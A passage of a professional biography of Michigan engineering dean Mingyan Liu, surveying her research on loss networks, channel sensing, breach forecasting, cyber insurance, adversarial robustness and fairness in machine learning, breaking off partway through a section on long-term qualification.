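# Mingyan Liu: a professional biography

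## Doctoral training at Maryland and early research on networks

Mingyan Liu is an electrical engineer who has been dean of engineering at the University of Michigan since 15 May 2026. She joined the Michigan faculty in 2000, the year she finished her doctorate, and has stayed there since. She first worked on modelling communication networks, turned to security data and the economics of cyber risk around 2013, and later also studied machine learning in which decisions change the people being judged. Before becoming dean, she chaired electrical and computer engineering at Michigan and then served as an associate dean. Her official profile, Michigan Engineering's *Dean Mingyan Liu*, lists her fields as sequential decision and learning theory, game theory, and incentive mechanisms. She had used all of these in her work on networks before she turned to security.

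Liu earned her bachelor's degree at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 1995. She moved to the University of Maryland, College Park, for a master's in systems engineering (1997) and a doctorate in electrical engineering (2000). John Baras supervised her for both degrees. He directed a NASA-sponsored centre for satellite and hybrid networks at Maryland, and Liu's early reports appeared in the centre's series. She joined Michigan's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science in September 2000.

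### Loss networks

Both Maryland theses deal with loss networks, in which every call takes a fixed amount of bandwidth on each link of its route and holds it until the call ends. If no route has enough room, the call is lost instead of waiting in a queue. The telephone system is the standard example. Planners most want to know a loss network's blocking probability, the chance that an arriving call will be lost. This probability also matters in data networks that reserve capacity for each connection.

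For a single link there is an exact answer, the Erlang formula. Let the link have room for C calls, and let ν be the offered load, meaning the average number of calls that would be in progress if the link refused none. Then the blocking probability is

E(ν, C) = (ν^C / C!) ÷ (1 + ν + ν²/2! + … + ν^C / C!)

If the link has room for two calls and a load of one, this comes to 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2, so the link blocks one call in five.

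An exact calculation is much harder for a whole network, because it has to track how many calls of each class are on each route. In *Performance Analysis and Multi-Objective Design for Multirate Multihop Loss Networks*, Liu and Baras (1999) point out that the amount of computation grows exponentially with both the number of routes and the number of classes. The alternative is discrete event simulation, in which a computer plays out every arrival and departure. In her master's thesis, *Performance Evaluation in Multi-Rate, Multi-Hop Communication Networks*, Liu (1997) accepted that simulation was accurate but found it too slow for use on a running network or for design, where an engineer has to repeat the run for every variation of the plan.

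Liu built on an existing shortcut, the fixed-point method. It assumes that each link blocks calls independently of the others and receives only the traffic that the rest of the route would let through. The load on each link then depends on the blocking elsewhere, which in turn depends on the load. The computer starts from a guess and recalculates the loads and blocking until they reach an equilibrium, where the values stop changing.

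The method overestimates blocking when two of the links from the example above are in a row and a single stream of calls crosses both. Each link receives a load of 1 − B, where B is the blocking on the other, and repeated substitution in B = E(1 − B, 2) settles at about 0.16. The chance of failing on at least one link is then about 0.30. The true answer is still 0.2, because both links carry the same calls and fill up together. The assumption of independence is bad here, but it improves when many different routes cross each link and when traffic is heavy.

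Liu adapted the method to routing that responds to congestion. In the scheme she studied, each call takes the route whose most congested link has the most free bandwidth. Earlier work on such routing had mostly assumed routes of one or two links. Routes in a sparse network are longer and share links, so calculating the probability of choosing a given route requires a lot of computation. Liu and Baras (2004), in *Fixed Point Approximation for Multirate Multihop Loss Networks With State-Dependent Routing*, gave two algorithms that simplify this calculation. The first accounts for the links a route shares with its alternatives but ignores the links those alternatives share with one another. The second compares only the most congested link of each route.

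They tested both algorithms against simulation. On a five-node network with a direct link between every pair of nodes, the first algorithm differed from the simulated blocking probability by less than one percentage point on average and by 1.7 points at worst. The second overestimated blocking by around 300 per cent in the lightest traffic and became usable only where the network was blocking more than a tenth of calls. On a larger network of 16 nodes and 31 links, modelled on a commercial one, the first algorithm was off by about 0.7 points on average under heavy load. Both tend to overestimate blocking because they model a router that reacts to congestion as one that picks routes with fixed probabilities, which performs worse. A planner who relies on them will buy somewhat too much capacity, which is safer than buying too little.

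On the five-node network, the second algorithm at one point swung back and forth and converged only with heavy damping of each step. Liu and Baras thought the network probably had two equilibria. When calls can take roundabout routes, they use up links that later calls need for their direct routes, so those calls take roundabout routes too. The usual remedy is trunk reservation, which admits a call to a longer route only if some spare capacity would remain. In their test, it cut blocking for every class of call.

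Liu's dissertation, *Network Performance Modeling, Design and Dimensioning Technologies* (2000), brought this work together and reported approximations a hundred to a thousand times faster than discrete event simulation. It also included a quicker method for networks with a natural hierarchy, which *Hierarchical Loss Network Model for Performance Evaluation* (2000) sets out. The computer solves each cluster of nodes separately, then the traffic between clusters, and alternates between the two until they agree. Liu then connected the models to optimisation software so that engineers could weigh design goals against each other without running a new simulation each time. The dissertation's title ends in "Technologies" in two Maryland catalogue entries, including the university repository's, but in "Methodologies" in the reference list of the 2004 article, so "Technologies" is better supported.

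### Which channel to sense

At Maryland, Liu studied how well a given routing rule performed. In much of her work at Michigan, she looked for the best rule. This is a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the situation for later choices.

The best-known example from her network years concerns a radio user without a licence, who may transmit only when the licence holder is not transmitting. There are several channels, but the user has time to check only one in each time slot. If that channel is free, the user transmits and earns one unit of reward. If it is busy, the user earns nothing in that slot. Checking a channel also yields information, so a choice that looks slightly worse now might in principle bring more reward later. A myopic policy ignores that possibility and takes the best immediate reward at each step.

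In *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2007), Qing Zhao, Bhaskar Krishnamachari and Keqin Liu proved that the myopic policy is optimal for two channels and conjectured that it is optimal for any number. Mingyan Liu joined Zhao and Krishnamachari for the follow-up work, along with Sahand Ahmad at Michigan and Tara Javidi at San Diego.

In the model that Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access*, used, each channel is either good or bad. A good channel stays good in the next slot with probability p11, and a bad one turns good with probability p01. All channels follow the same two probabilities, independently of one another. The user cannot see the channels it does not check, so it keeps a belief ω for each, the probability that the channel is good. After each slot the user updates the beliefs:

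- if it checked the channel and found it good, the new belief is p11;
- if it checked the channel and found it bad, the new belief is p01;
- if it did not check the channel, the new belief is ω·p11 + (1 − ω)·p01.

The myopic policy checks the channel with the highest belief.

For example, two channels, A and B, might each have p11 = 0.8 and p01 = 0.2. Each is good half the time in the long run, so both beliefs start at 0.5. The update for an unchecked channel simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6ω. One possible run follows.

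| Slot | Beliefs before sensing (A, B) | Channel sensed | Result | Beliefs for next slot (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | A (tie) | good | 0.80, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.50 | A | bad | 0.20, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.50 | B | bad | 0.32, 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.32, 0.20 | A | good | 0.80, 0.32 |

The user stays on a channel after a good result and switches after a bad one. With two channels, no rule does better, even if the user knows the state of both channels in the previous slot. If the current channel was good, it has a 0.8 chance of being good again, the highest possible, so the user should stay. If it was bad, its chance is 0.2 and the other channel's is either 0.8 or 0.2, so switching never lowers the chance of success. At least one channel was good in the previous slot three quarters of the time, so the user succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, compared with 0.5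 for a user who never switches.

This argument fails with three or more channels, because a user leaving a bad channel would benefit from knowing which of the others was good. Ahmad and colleagues still proved that the myopic policy is optimal for any number of channels whenever p11 ≥ p01, over a finite or an infinite horizon. The rule is just as simple as before. The user keeps a good channel, or sends a bad one to the back of the line and takes the next. The user needs to know the starting order and which of the two probabilities is larger, but not their values.

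The proof works backwards from the last slot, where taking the best immediate reward is clearly optimal. The hard step compares two users who cycle through the same channels in the same order, each moving on only after a bad result, with one starting a channel behind the other. Ahmad and colleagues let both users face the same sequence of channel states and showed that the user behind earns at most one unit of reward less, whatever those states are. This bound is enough to prove that starting with a less promising channel never increases the expected reward. Earlier attempts relied on convexity properties of the expected reward and could not handle more than two channels without extra conditions.

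When p11 < p01, a channel that is bad now is more likely to be good in the next slot than one that is good now, and the conjecture is only partly true. The myopic policy is still optimal for two or three channels, and for any number if the user values a reward one slot later at no more than half of a reward now. The paper gives a counterexample with four channels, where p11 = 0.1, p01 = 0.9, the beliefs are 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and four slots remain. The myopic policy earns 2.401863 on average, while checking the 0.98 channel first and then following the myopic policy earns 2.402968.

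The gap is about 0.05 per cent, and it arises because finding the first channel bad leads to a higher expected total. A user who finds it good can expect about 2.40 units over the four slots. One who finds it bad gets nothing at once but can expect about 2.50, because that channel will almost certainly be good next time while the others are probably about to turn bad. Checking the 0.98 channel first doubles the chance of finding a bad channel from 1 to 2 per cent. The paper describes negative correlation as the less practical case, which is fair for most radio traffic, so the counterexample matters more for the theory than for a working radio.

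The restriction to one channel at a time matters more. *On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* (2011) gives counterexamples to the myopic policy's optimality when a user can sense several channels per slot, and finds the policy optimal only in a small subset of cases where the user senses two. Liu returned to the question in *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013), which looks for a single framework for the conditions under which the policy is optimal.

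### Learning the probabilities

Channel sensing is a special case of the restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several "arms", as on a row of slot machines, to earn as much as possible. In the classic version, an arm changes only when the player chooses it. John Gittins showed in the 1970s how to solve this version by giving each arm an index and playing the arm with the highest one. Restless arms keep changing even when the player doesn't choose them, as radio channels do, and no efficient general solution is known.

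A user can do without the exact probabilities if the channels all behave alike, but otherwise has to learn which are worth using. Cem Tekin and Liu studied this learning problem in *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011), which was published in a journal in 2012. A restless arm's state when the player returns to it depends on how long the player was away, so a plain average of past rewards mixes unlike situations. Their regenerative cycle algorithm waits until an arm reaches a chosen state, then learns from what happens until the arm next returns to that state. Joined together, these cycles resemble the record of an arm played without interruption, so Tekin and Liu could reuse their proof for the easier case, in which an arm's state changes only when it is played.

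They measured success by regret, the reward lost through not knowing the best arm from the start, and proved that it grows only with the logarithm of time. The guarantee requires some prior knowledge of the system, as noted in *Online Learning for Combinatorial Network Optimization with Restless Markovian Rewards* (2011), which borrows parts of the policy and proof. Regret is also measured against a player who always uses the single best arm, and other strategies can earn more. In the two-channel example above, that player earns 0.5 per slot, while the switching rule earns 0.65. Wang, Huang and Lui (2020), in *Restless-UCB, an Efficient and Low-complexity Algorithm for Online Restless Bandits*, later removed from the regret bound a factor that grew exponentially with the number of arms and states.

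### Sensors in the soil

From 2005 to 2014 Liu also worked on a NASA project to build wireless networks that measure moisture underground. Satellites can estimate soil moisture over large areas, but their operators need ground readings to check the estimates. NASA first developed the networks, called SoilSCAPE, to validate data from aircraft and from missions such as its Soil Moisture Active Passive satellite. A series of awards under the agency's information-systems technology programme funded the work, according to NASA's *A Sensor Web Approach for Soil Moisture*.

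Liu led the instrumentation of the sensor network. The team deployed it in Oklahoma in 2010 and in California from 2011, and later added sites in Arizona and Michigan. Michigan Engineering, the college she now heads, calls the Oklahoma and California deployments the first large-scale soil-moisture sensor networks in an open field. At its largest, the project ran more than 200 wireless nodes, with 6 to 27 at each site. The dataset NASA publishes has readings taken every 20 minutes at depths of roughly 5, 20 and 50 centimetres.

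A node in a field has limited energy, so deciding when to measure is again a sequential decision problem. Liu and Xiaopei Wu, a visiting student, won a best paper award for a paper on this problem at the 2012 ACM/IEEE conference on information processing in sensor networks. The University of Maryland's *Alumna Mingyan Liu promoted to full professor; wins best paper award* (2012) describes their aim as tracking moisture accurately over time with as few measurements as possible. They used compressive sensing, which rebuilds a whole signal from a small number of samples. It works when a suitable mathematical description can capture nearly all of the signal in a few components.

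### Games and contracts for spectrum

The channel-sensing model has a single user, whose actions don't affect the channels. Real users interfere with one another, and by 2008 Liu was writing about that interference as a game. The bibliography *Mingyan Liu* lists a 2008 paper on spectrum sharing as a congestion game and two 2012 journal articles on congestion games.

In a congestion game, what a player gets from a resource depends on how many others choose it. Suppose three radio users share two channels, one carrying 6 units of data and the other 3, and users on the same channel split it evenly. If two take the larger channel and one takes the smaller, each gets 3 units. Any user who switched alone would get less, so this is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. But radio users far enough apart do not interfere with each other. If the user on the smaller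 channel is out of range of the other two, it can move to the larger one and get all 6 units. Liu's 2012 article on congestion games on graphs deals with this setting, where it matters which users are near each other. The other article is about the price of anarchy, a measure of how much the group loses when everyone chooses selfishly.

Liu also published on the economics of spectrum, covering auctions in 2009 and, in 2012 and 2013, contracts through which a licence holder could sell spare spectrum. The seller does not know how much each buyer needs the bandwidth, and buyers have reason to understate it. Contract theory's usual solution is a menu of offers, priced so that each kind of buyer does best by choosing the one meant for it. This is an incentive mechanism, a set of rules, payments or tests designed so that self-interested people act as the designer wants. Liu was already working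 with hidden information and self-interested parties when her first papers on internet security data appeared in 2013.

### Early awards and promotions

Her first major grant was a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to junior faculty, for a project called "Capacity-Driven Design of Large-Scale Wireless Sensor Networks". Michigan Engineering dates the award to 2002, while the University of Maryland's *Mingyan Liu Promoted at University of Michigan* (2006) dates it to 2003. Michigan promoted her to associate professor with tenure in May 2006. In Maryland's notice of the promotion, Baras called her "a truly outstanding researcher and educator" and said she was the first graduate of Maryland's master's programme in systems engineering to win tenure at a leading research university. She became a full professor in 2012.

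The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers elected her a Fellow in its class of 2014. The University of Maryland's *Alum Mingyan Liu named IEEE Fellow* (2013) gives the citation as "for contributions to modeling of wireless ad-hoc and sensor networks".

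## Forecasting data breaches and pricing cyber risk

Liu moved into security around 2013, when her Michigan colleague Michael Bailey asked whether she could model a set of measurements from millions of internet hosts. The data recorded spam, phishing and other malicious activity, machine by machine. In a 2019 profile by University of Michigan Innovation Partnerships, Liu recalled wanting to know whether the data could also show how secure whole organisations were. Security at that level matters because insurers and business partners deal with companies, and breach reports name them.

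### Badly run networks

Security specialists had long believed that badly run networks cause trouble for everyone else, but the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Zhang, Durumeric and colleagues tested this belief across the internet in *On the Mismanagement and Maliciousness of Networks* (2014). Bailey and Liu were co-authors, as was Manish Karir, then at the US Department of Homeland Security.

They gathered data on eight signs of poor network management that an outsider can observe. They found 22,284 mail servers that forward messages from anyone to anyone, which helps spammers. They also found 27 million open DNS resolvers, servers that look up internet addresses for anyone who asks and that attackers use to flood victims with traffic. The team then measured how many of each network's addresses appeared on any of 12 blacklists of spammers, phishing sites and attackers.

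Worse-managed networks had more blacklisted addresses. A score combining six of the signs of mismanagement had a rank correlation of 0.64 with blacklisting, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. For open resolvers alone, the correlation was 0.59.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that mismanagement causes malicious activity. They couldn't run an experiment, so they used an algorithm that infers causes from the correlations that remain after controlling for other variables. The four other variables were a country's GDP, its GDP per person, and a network's numbers of customers and peers. The algorithm partly accounts for hidden common causes, but four coarse variables give it little information, and the correlation is better established than the causal claim. Ransbotham (2017) later found a link between security management and better security, using detailed data from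 an anonymous provider.

### Forecasting incidents

The next step was to predict which organisations would suffer an incident, without any help from the organisations themselves. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, used 258 features of each organisation's network. (The first author is Yang Liu, then also at Michigan; Mingyan Liu is the last.) The features were:

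- five signs of mismanagement from the 2014 study, mostly as the share of systems with the fault;
- 180 daily counts of the organisation's addresses on blacklists, covering 60 days each for spam, phishing and scanning;
- 72 statistics drawn from those counts, such as how long a bad spell lasted and how often bad spells returned;
- the organisation's size, in internet addresses.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees built from random parts of the data, turned these into a risk score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold and flags every organisation that scores above it.

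The team drew its known victims from three public collections, using more than 1,000 incidents between August 2013 and December 2014. They trained the model on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. For the VERIS Community Database, the largest collection, they trained on incidents from August to December 2013 and tested on those from 2014. A random split, which is common in machine learning, would have let the model learn from later incidents to predict earlier ones.

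The true positive rate below is the share of victims that the model flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-victims that it flagged.

| Test incidents | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hackmageddon | 96% | 10% |
| VERIS Community Database | 88% | 10% |
| Web Hacking Incidents Database | 80% | 5% |
| All three | 90% | 10% |

A different threshold gave 88 and 4 per cent on the combined data. These were forecasts one month ahead. The team also forecast up to 12 months ahead, using only the VERIS incidents, and the model did about as well.

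When they trained the model on one kind of feature at a time, the 72 statistics worked best. Of these, the length and frequency of bad spells mattered about twice as much as their severity, so how quickly an organisation cleans up seems to predict breaches better than how much malicious traffic it sends. The signs of mismanagement were the weakest predictors alone, but they improved the predictions a lot when combined with the others.

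The paper also reports that the model would have flagged four of the five biggest breaches of 2014 at a threshold of 0.85. That result is fragile, because Home Depot scored exactly 0.85 and Target, the one miss, scored 0.84. For JP Morgan, the paper's chart shows the score of a hosting company that the bank used.

### What "90 percent accuracy" means

The university has publicised this work as technology that predicts with "up to 90 percent accuracy" how likely criminals are to exploit a company within the next year (Michigan IT, *Mingyan Liu named 2018 Distinguished University Innovator*, 2018). The paper reports an overall accuracy of 90 per cent, but for its one-month forecasts.

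The phrase is still easy to misread. Accuracy is the share of all organisations, victims or not, that the model classifies correctly. Victims made up far less than 1 per cent of the organisations in the data, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that flagged no organisations would be useless but more than 99 per cent accurate.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 firms will suffer a breach. With a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the model flags 18 of those 20 firms and 98 of the other 980, so 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16 per cent, are correct. At the other threshold, with rates of 88 and 4 per cent, about 31 per cent would be correct.

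An insurer can still use these predictions to set premiums, because a flagged firm in the example has a 16 per cent chance of a breach, against 0.2 per cent for an unflagged one. They would be a poor basis for telling a particular firm that a breach is coming.

### QuadMetrics and FICO

Liu and her team launched the company QuadMetrics in late 2014. One product, Signet Scope, rated an organisation's security from outside. The other, Signet Profile, helped companies plan their security budgets and could help insurers set premiums. *Cloudy With a Chance of Breach*, a set of slides by Karir, Liu and colleagues for network operators, also listed Homeland Security and companies checking their suppliers as possible users. The 2015 paper gives QuadMetrics as an affiliation for Mingyan Liu and Karir, so both had a commercial interest in the method.

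FICO, the company known for consumer credit scores, bought QuadMetrics in 2016, about 18 months after its launch. University of Michigan Innovation Partnerships called this a record for a Michigan start-up. By May 2019 FICO was selling company security scores that drew on QuadMetrics' research. Liu received an award from the Department of Homeland Security in 2016 and the university's Distinguished University Innovator Award in 2018.

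### The firms that scans cannot score

The accuracy of a score based on internet addresses depends on how well those addresses are matched to organisations. The 2015 data included an attack on the website of Mansfield, Ohio. The city rented space from Linode, a cloud hosting company, so the model had to use Linode's entire network as a stand-in for the city. Many small firms also have no addresses of their own to scan.

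Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, tried using the firm's website instead. Their program visits the home page and a few other pages and records the technologies it detects, such as WordPress or a particular version of a code library, which gives 1,013 features for each site. The training data combined incidents from the VERIS database and ransomware attacks, all from 2022 and 2023, along with 3,971 websites with no known incident. The program worked on more than 95 per cent of the victims' websites.

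At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the model identified 78 per cent of the VERIS victims and 60.5 per cent of the ransomware victims. The 2015 model identified 88 per cent of its VERIS victims at the same rate, though the incidents were different, but the new method can cover far more firms.

The model doesn't yet forecast incidents. The team visited the websites after the incidents, so some of what the model learned could be a result of the breach. The model did worse with archived copies of the sites from before each incident, which the team attributed to gaps in the archive. They plan to train a forecasting model once they have collected enough live data.

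The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem, and it affects the 2015 model too. Victims come from breach reports, which over-represent large organisations and heavily regulated sectors, while the comparison group comes from the internet at large. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme had warned that a model could do well on such data just by distinguishing large companies from small ones. Sarabi and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping websites without a privacy policy, but their results suggest that much of it remains. Given one victim and one non-victim from the VERIS test, a model that uses only each organisation's business sector gives the victim the higher score 90.7 per cent of the time. The figure is 92.3 per cent for a model that uses only the website features and 94.9 per cent for one that uses both.

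An insurer would also need to adjust the scores before reading them as probabilities. They match the actual share of victims in the study's data, but about three in ten organisations in that data were victims, far more than in the economy as a whole.

### Why firms spend too little

Even an accurate score doesn't give a firm a reason to improve. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2014 that a network that lets out traffic with forged addresses mainly endangers others, so its owner gains little from fixing the fault. This is interdependent security, in which one organisation's security spending changes the risk others face. Liu studied it mostly with Parinaz Naghizadeh, a co-author of the 2015 paper, and Mohammad Mahdi Khalili, using the kind of game theory she had earlier applied to radio spectrum.

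For example, two identical firms might each expect to lose 20 a year to attacks. Either can spend 6 on security, which cuts its own expected loss by 4 and the other firm's by 4. The spending saves the pair 8 but saves the firm that pays only 4, so in equilibrium neither invests and each has an expected cost of 20. If both invested, each would expect to lose 12 and would spend 6, for a total of 18.

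Ordinary insurance makes this worse, because a fully insured firm doesn't even save the 4. In *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018) studied the effect of having the insurer assess each firm before setting its premium. Their model has one profit-seeking insurer and several firms that dislike risk and can refuse cover. The insurer measures each firm's security effort imperfectly, then offers a contract with a base premium, a discount that grows with the measured effort, and a share of losses that it will pay.

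The discount rewards firms for improving their security, although being insured still reduces their incentive to do so. Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu found conditions under which the discount has the stronger effect when risks are interdependent. Under those conditions, security is better than it would be without insurance, and the insurer also earns more.

The two firms above show where the insurer's profit comes from. Suppose the insurer can see who has invested, and offers full cover for 13 to a firm that has and for 20 to one that hasn't. A firm that invests pays 13 + 6 = 19, less than the 20 it would pay otherwise. The insurer expects claims of 12 from each firm, so it keeps 1 per firm. It can afford the discount because it covers both firms, so it gains when one firm's investment lowers the other's losses. If one firm refuses cover, the insurer no longer has a reason to pay for the other's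 investment, and the firm that refused is back to a cost of 20.

It is harder to keep everyone in when there are more firms. With a third firm, each investment saves each of the three 4. If all of them invest, each loses 8 and spends 6, for a total of 14. If one stays out, the other two still gain by investing, because each investment costs 6 and saves the pair 8. The outsider loses 12 and spends nothing, so it does better on its own. Payments among the three can't solve this, because each would have to end up at 12 or less, and payments leave the average at 14.

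Naghizadeh and Liu had proved more generally, in *Opting Out of Incentive Mechanisms* (2016), that no incentive mechanism can guarantee the best level of investment in every case while also keeping participation voluntary and avoiding a deficit. Insurance can sometimes overcome this problem because firms will pay extra to be rid of risk. In the three-firm example, an extra 2 from each firm would be enough.

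Liu drew this research together in a 2021 book, *Embracing Risk*, which presents cyber insurance as an incentive mechanism. Insurers usually worry about covering firms that depend on each other, because one attack could cause many claims at once. Her work with Khalili and the economist Sasha Romanosky suggests that an insurer can gain by covering both a service provider and its customers, because it then has a reason to pay to make the provider safer. However, the 2018 model makes the strong assumption that there is only one insurer. In a competitive market, each insurer would cover only some of the affected firms and would gain less from any one firm's improvement.

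### Making software vendors pay

Software has a similar problem, because customers bear most of the cost of a vendor's mistakes. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025), in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, argue that this gives vendors a strong incentive to rush products to market. They propose making vendors liable for the harm, with supporting legal, technical and financial arrangements, some of which do not exist yet. Their scheme relies mainly on the market and voluntary participation, with some regulation. They use the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a case study and work through what might have happened under the scheme.

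The Biden administration had already called for software liability in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, and Dempsey (2025) argued in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that it would also serve the Trump administration's goals. Musser (2025), in the New York University Law Review, noted that the outage came amid renewed interest in federal legislation.

Woods warns that insurance could undermine liability, because vendors might pass the cost to an insurer and go on writing software as before. The same temptation arises in the 2018 model, where the insurer counters it by assessing the client first. To do that here, an insurer would need a reliable way to judge how carefully a vendor writes software, which is a different task from scoring a company's network. The emphasis on voluntary participation also raises the problem that Naghizadeh and Liu identified, at least where a vendor can benefit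 from others' efforts without joining.

### The cost to the public

Liability also requires an estimate of the harm a failure has done. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) estimated this harm for three large breaches, counting only identity theft. They first calculated the cost to each victim from unrecovered money, legal fees, lost time and health care, using six US government surveys from 2008 to 2021 that included 41,091 victims. In 2021 dollars, the average fell from $1,110 in 2008 to $853 in 2014 and $244 in 2018. They attribute much of the fall to chip cards and better fraud detection, but the survey also changed its sample in 2016.

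To link thefts to breaches, the team then identified 19 events that exposed at least 10 million records and compared the number of victims in the six months before and after each one. They tried nine delays between a breach and the start of the later period, from zero to eight months. The increase was statistically significant for delays of one and two months, and they found no significant increase around months without a large breach.

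Their lower bound is the monthly increase starting two months after a particular breach, multiplied by six months and by the cost per victim. For Target, that is 59,714 × 6 × $853.41, or about $306 million.

The upper bound follows the stolen records until the end of 2021. It assumes that records lose 20 per cent of their value to criminals each month. The team divided all identity thefts in a month by the pool of stolen records, discounted in this way, and fitted a curve to the result. If C(k) is the fitted number of victims per 100,000 records in month k, a breach of B records in month t leads to

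V = sum of B × 0.8^(k − t) × C(k) ÷ 100,000, for every month k from t + 2 onwards

They then multiplied each month's victims by the cost per victim at that time.

| Breach | Records exposed | Settlement | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2009 | 130 million | $107 million | $592.7 million | $179.1 billion |
| Target, 2013 | 40 million | $18.5 million | $305.8 million | $4.06 billion |
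| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million | up to $700 million | $263.8 million | $1.72 billion |

The lower bound is more than 5 times Heartland's settlement and about 16 times Target's. Equifax's settlement falls between the two bounds, so the estimates don't show whether the company paid too little.

The upper bound for Heartland is not credible. It implies 171.8 million victims from 130 million records, and a cost more than ten times the national cost of identity theft that the paper estimates for any single survey year. The method attributes every identity theft in the country to known breaches, and few breaches were known in the early years, so it greatly overstates the risk from each stolen record. The paper gives a rate of 75,205 victims per 100,000 records at the time of the Heartland breach. Its own fitted equation gives about 54,000, which matches the projected total but is still implausibly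 high.

The lower bounds are more plausible, but the true figures could still be below them. There was no survey between 2008 and 2012, so Alkarmi and colleagues estimated the months after the Heartland breach by drawing a smooth curve between those two surveys. Identity theft was rising over that period, so the curve would show an increase in 2009 even if the breach had harmed nobody. However, both bounds leave out harms other than identity theft, and they count a stolen card number the same as a stolen Social Security number, which is much harder to replace. That may make the Equifax figures too low, since the exposed data included Social Security numbers.

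## Fairness over time, adversarial inputs and gaming in machine learning

In 2018 Liu began publishing on adversarial examples, inputs altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. Her collaborators included Chaowei Xiao, a doctoral student at Michigan, and Bo Li, who was at the University of Illinois by 2020. Liu supervised Xiao and is listed as chair in the university's notice of his thesis defence in June 2020. His defence talk, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Xiao, 2020), covered attacks that work in the physical world and a way to reduce the threat. The 2018 papers deal mainly with images, but by 2019 the group was also designing objects to fool lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use.

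Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied software agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. Huan Zhang was one of two lead authors, and Liu, Xiao and Li were co-authors. In their model, an attacker changes what the agent observes but not the true situation, just as a wrong GPS reading doesn't change where a car is. During training, their defence searches in each situation for the small disturbance that would most change the agent's action, and adds a penalty that grows with the size of that change.

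They tested the defence in ten environments. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a standard agent scored 21 normally and −21 when the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. The robust agent scored 21 in both cases. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, the strongest attack cut a standard agent's reward from 5,271 to 884, but reduced a robust agent's reward only from 6,624 to 6,074. The defence was weaker in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the best robust agent lost more than half its reward.

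Four of the same researchers, without Liu, then developed a stronger attack by training a second agent to choose the most damaging disturbances (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*). On a simulated two-legged walker, an agent trained with the 2020 defence earned a reward of 2,908 under this attack, compared with 3,668 under the best earlier one. The researchers then trained agents against the new adversary, gave them a memory of past observations and kept a penalty like the 2020 one. This combination raised the worst-case reward in all four test environments, including from 3,028 to 4,806 in HalfCheetah.

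### Group retention

Liu's research on fairness deals with models whose decisions change the people they will judge later. Xueru Zhang, then at Michigan, led the main papers. In the first, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, modelled two groups of users who may leave a service that treats them badly. The size of each group follows

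N(t + 1) = N(t)π + β

where N(t) is the number of users at step t, π is the retention rate (the share who stay until the next step) and β is the number of new arrivals.

A group stops growing when departures equal arrivals, which happens at N = β ÷ (1 − π), where N is the group's size, β is the number of arrivals per step and π is the retention rate. With 100 arrivals per step, a group with a retention rate of 0.9 levels off at 1,000 users, while one with a rate of 0.8 levels off at 500 because its members are twice as likely to leave.

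The gap widens further if the model then favours the larger group. A developer who wants the fewest errors overall weights each group by its share of users. Suppose the developer must use one cut-off score for everyone, although each group has a different best cut-off. As the first group grows from half of all users to two thirds, the best compromise moves towards that group's best cut-off, so the model makes fewer mistakes about that group and more about the other. If retention changed to 0.92 and 0.75 as a result, the groups would settle at 1,250 and 400 users, and the larger one would have even more weight.

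Zhang and her co-authors proved that, from suitable starting conditions, such a gap keeps widening if a group's larger share raises its own retention and lowers the other group's. They warn that a group may eventually disappear from the system. But if new members arrive at a constant rate, each group always has at least its newest arrivals, so a group's share can approach zero only if the other group loses almost nobody.

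A fairness constraint requires some statistic of a classifier's decisions to be equal across groups. The result holds even under three common constraints: the same cut-off for both groups, the same share of positive decisions, and "equal opportunity". In this model the constraint itself creates the conflict, because it ties the two cut-offs together and the developer has to trade one group's errors against the other's. Without a constraint, the developer could give each group its own best cut-off, and the groups' relative sizes wouldn't matter.

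The proposed solution is to equalise whatever makes people leave. If errors drive them away, equal error rates keep the groups' sizes in proportion to their arrivals. If loan applicants leave because of rejections, the lender should equalise approval rates instead. Equality can still leave nobody better off. If the developer in the first example could equalise retention only by serving the larger group worse, until its retention also fell to 0.8, both groups would have 500 users.

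In simulations with artificial data, only the constraint of equal error rates kept the groups in proportion. Under the other constraints, a group could end up as a small minority even when more people were joining it. The team also trained classifiers on real income data, which don't show anyone leaving a service, so they used their model to simulate departures.

### Long-term qualification

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when people stay but their qualifications change. Its main example is a lender who cannot see who would repay and has to judge by credit score. The lender follows a myopic policy, setting the cut-off that earns the most now. The outcome of interest is each group's qualification rate, the share of its members who would repay.

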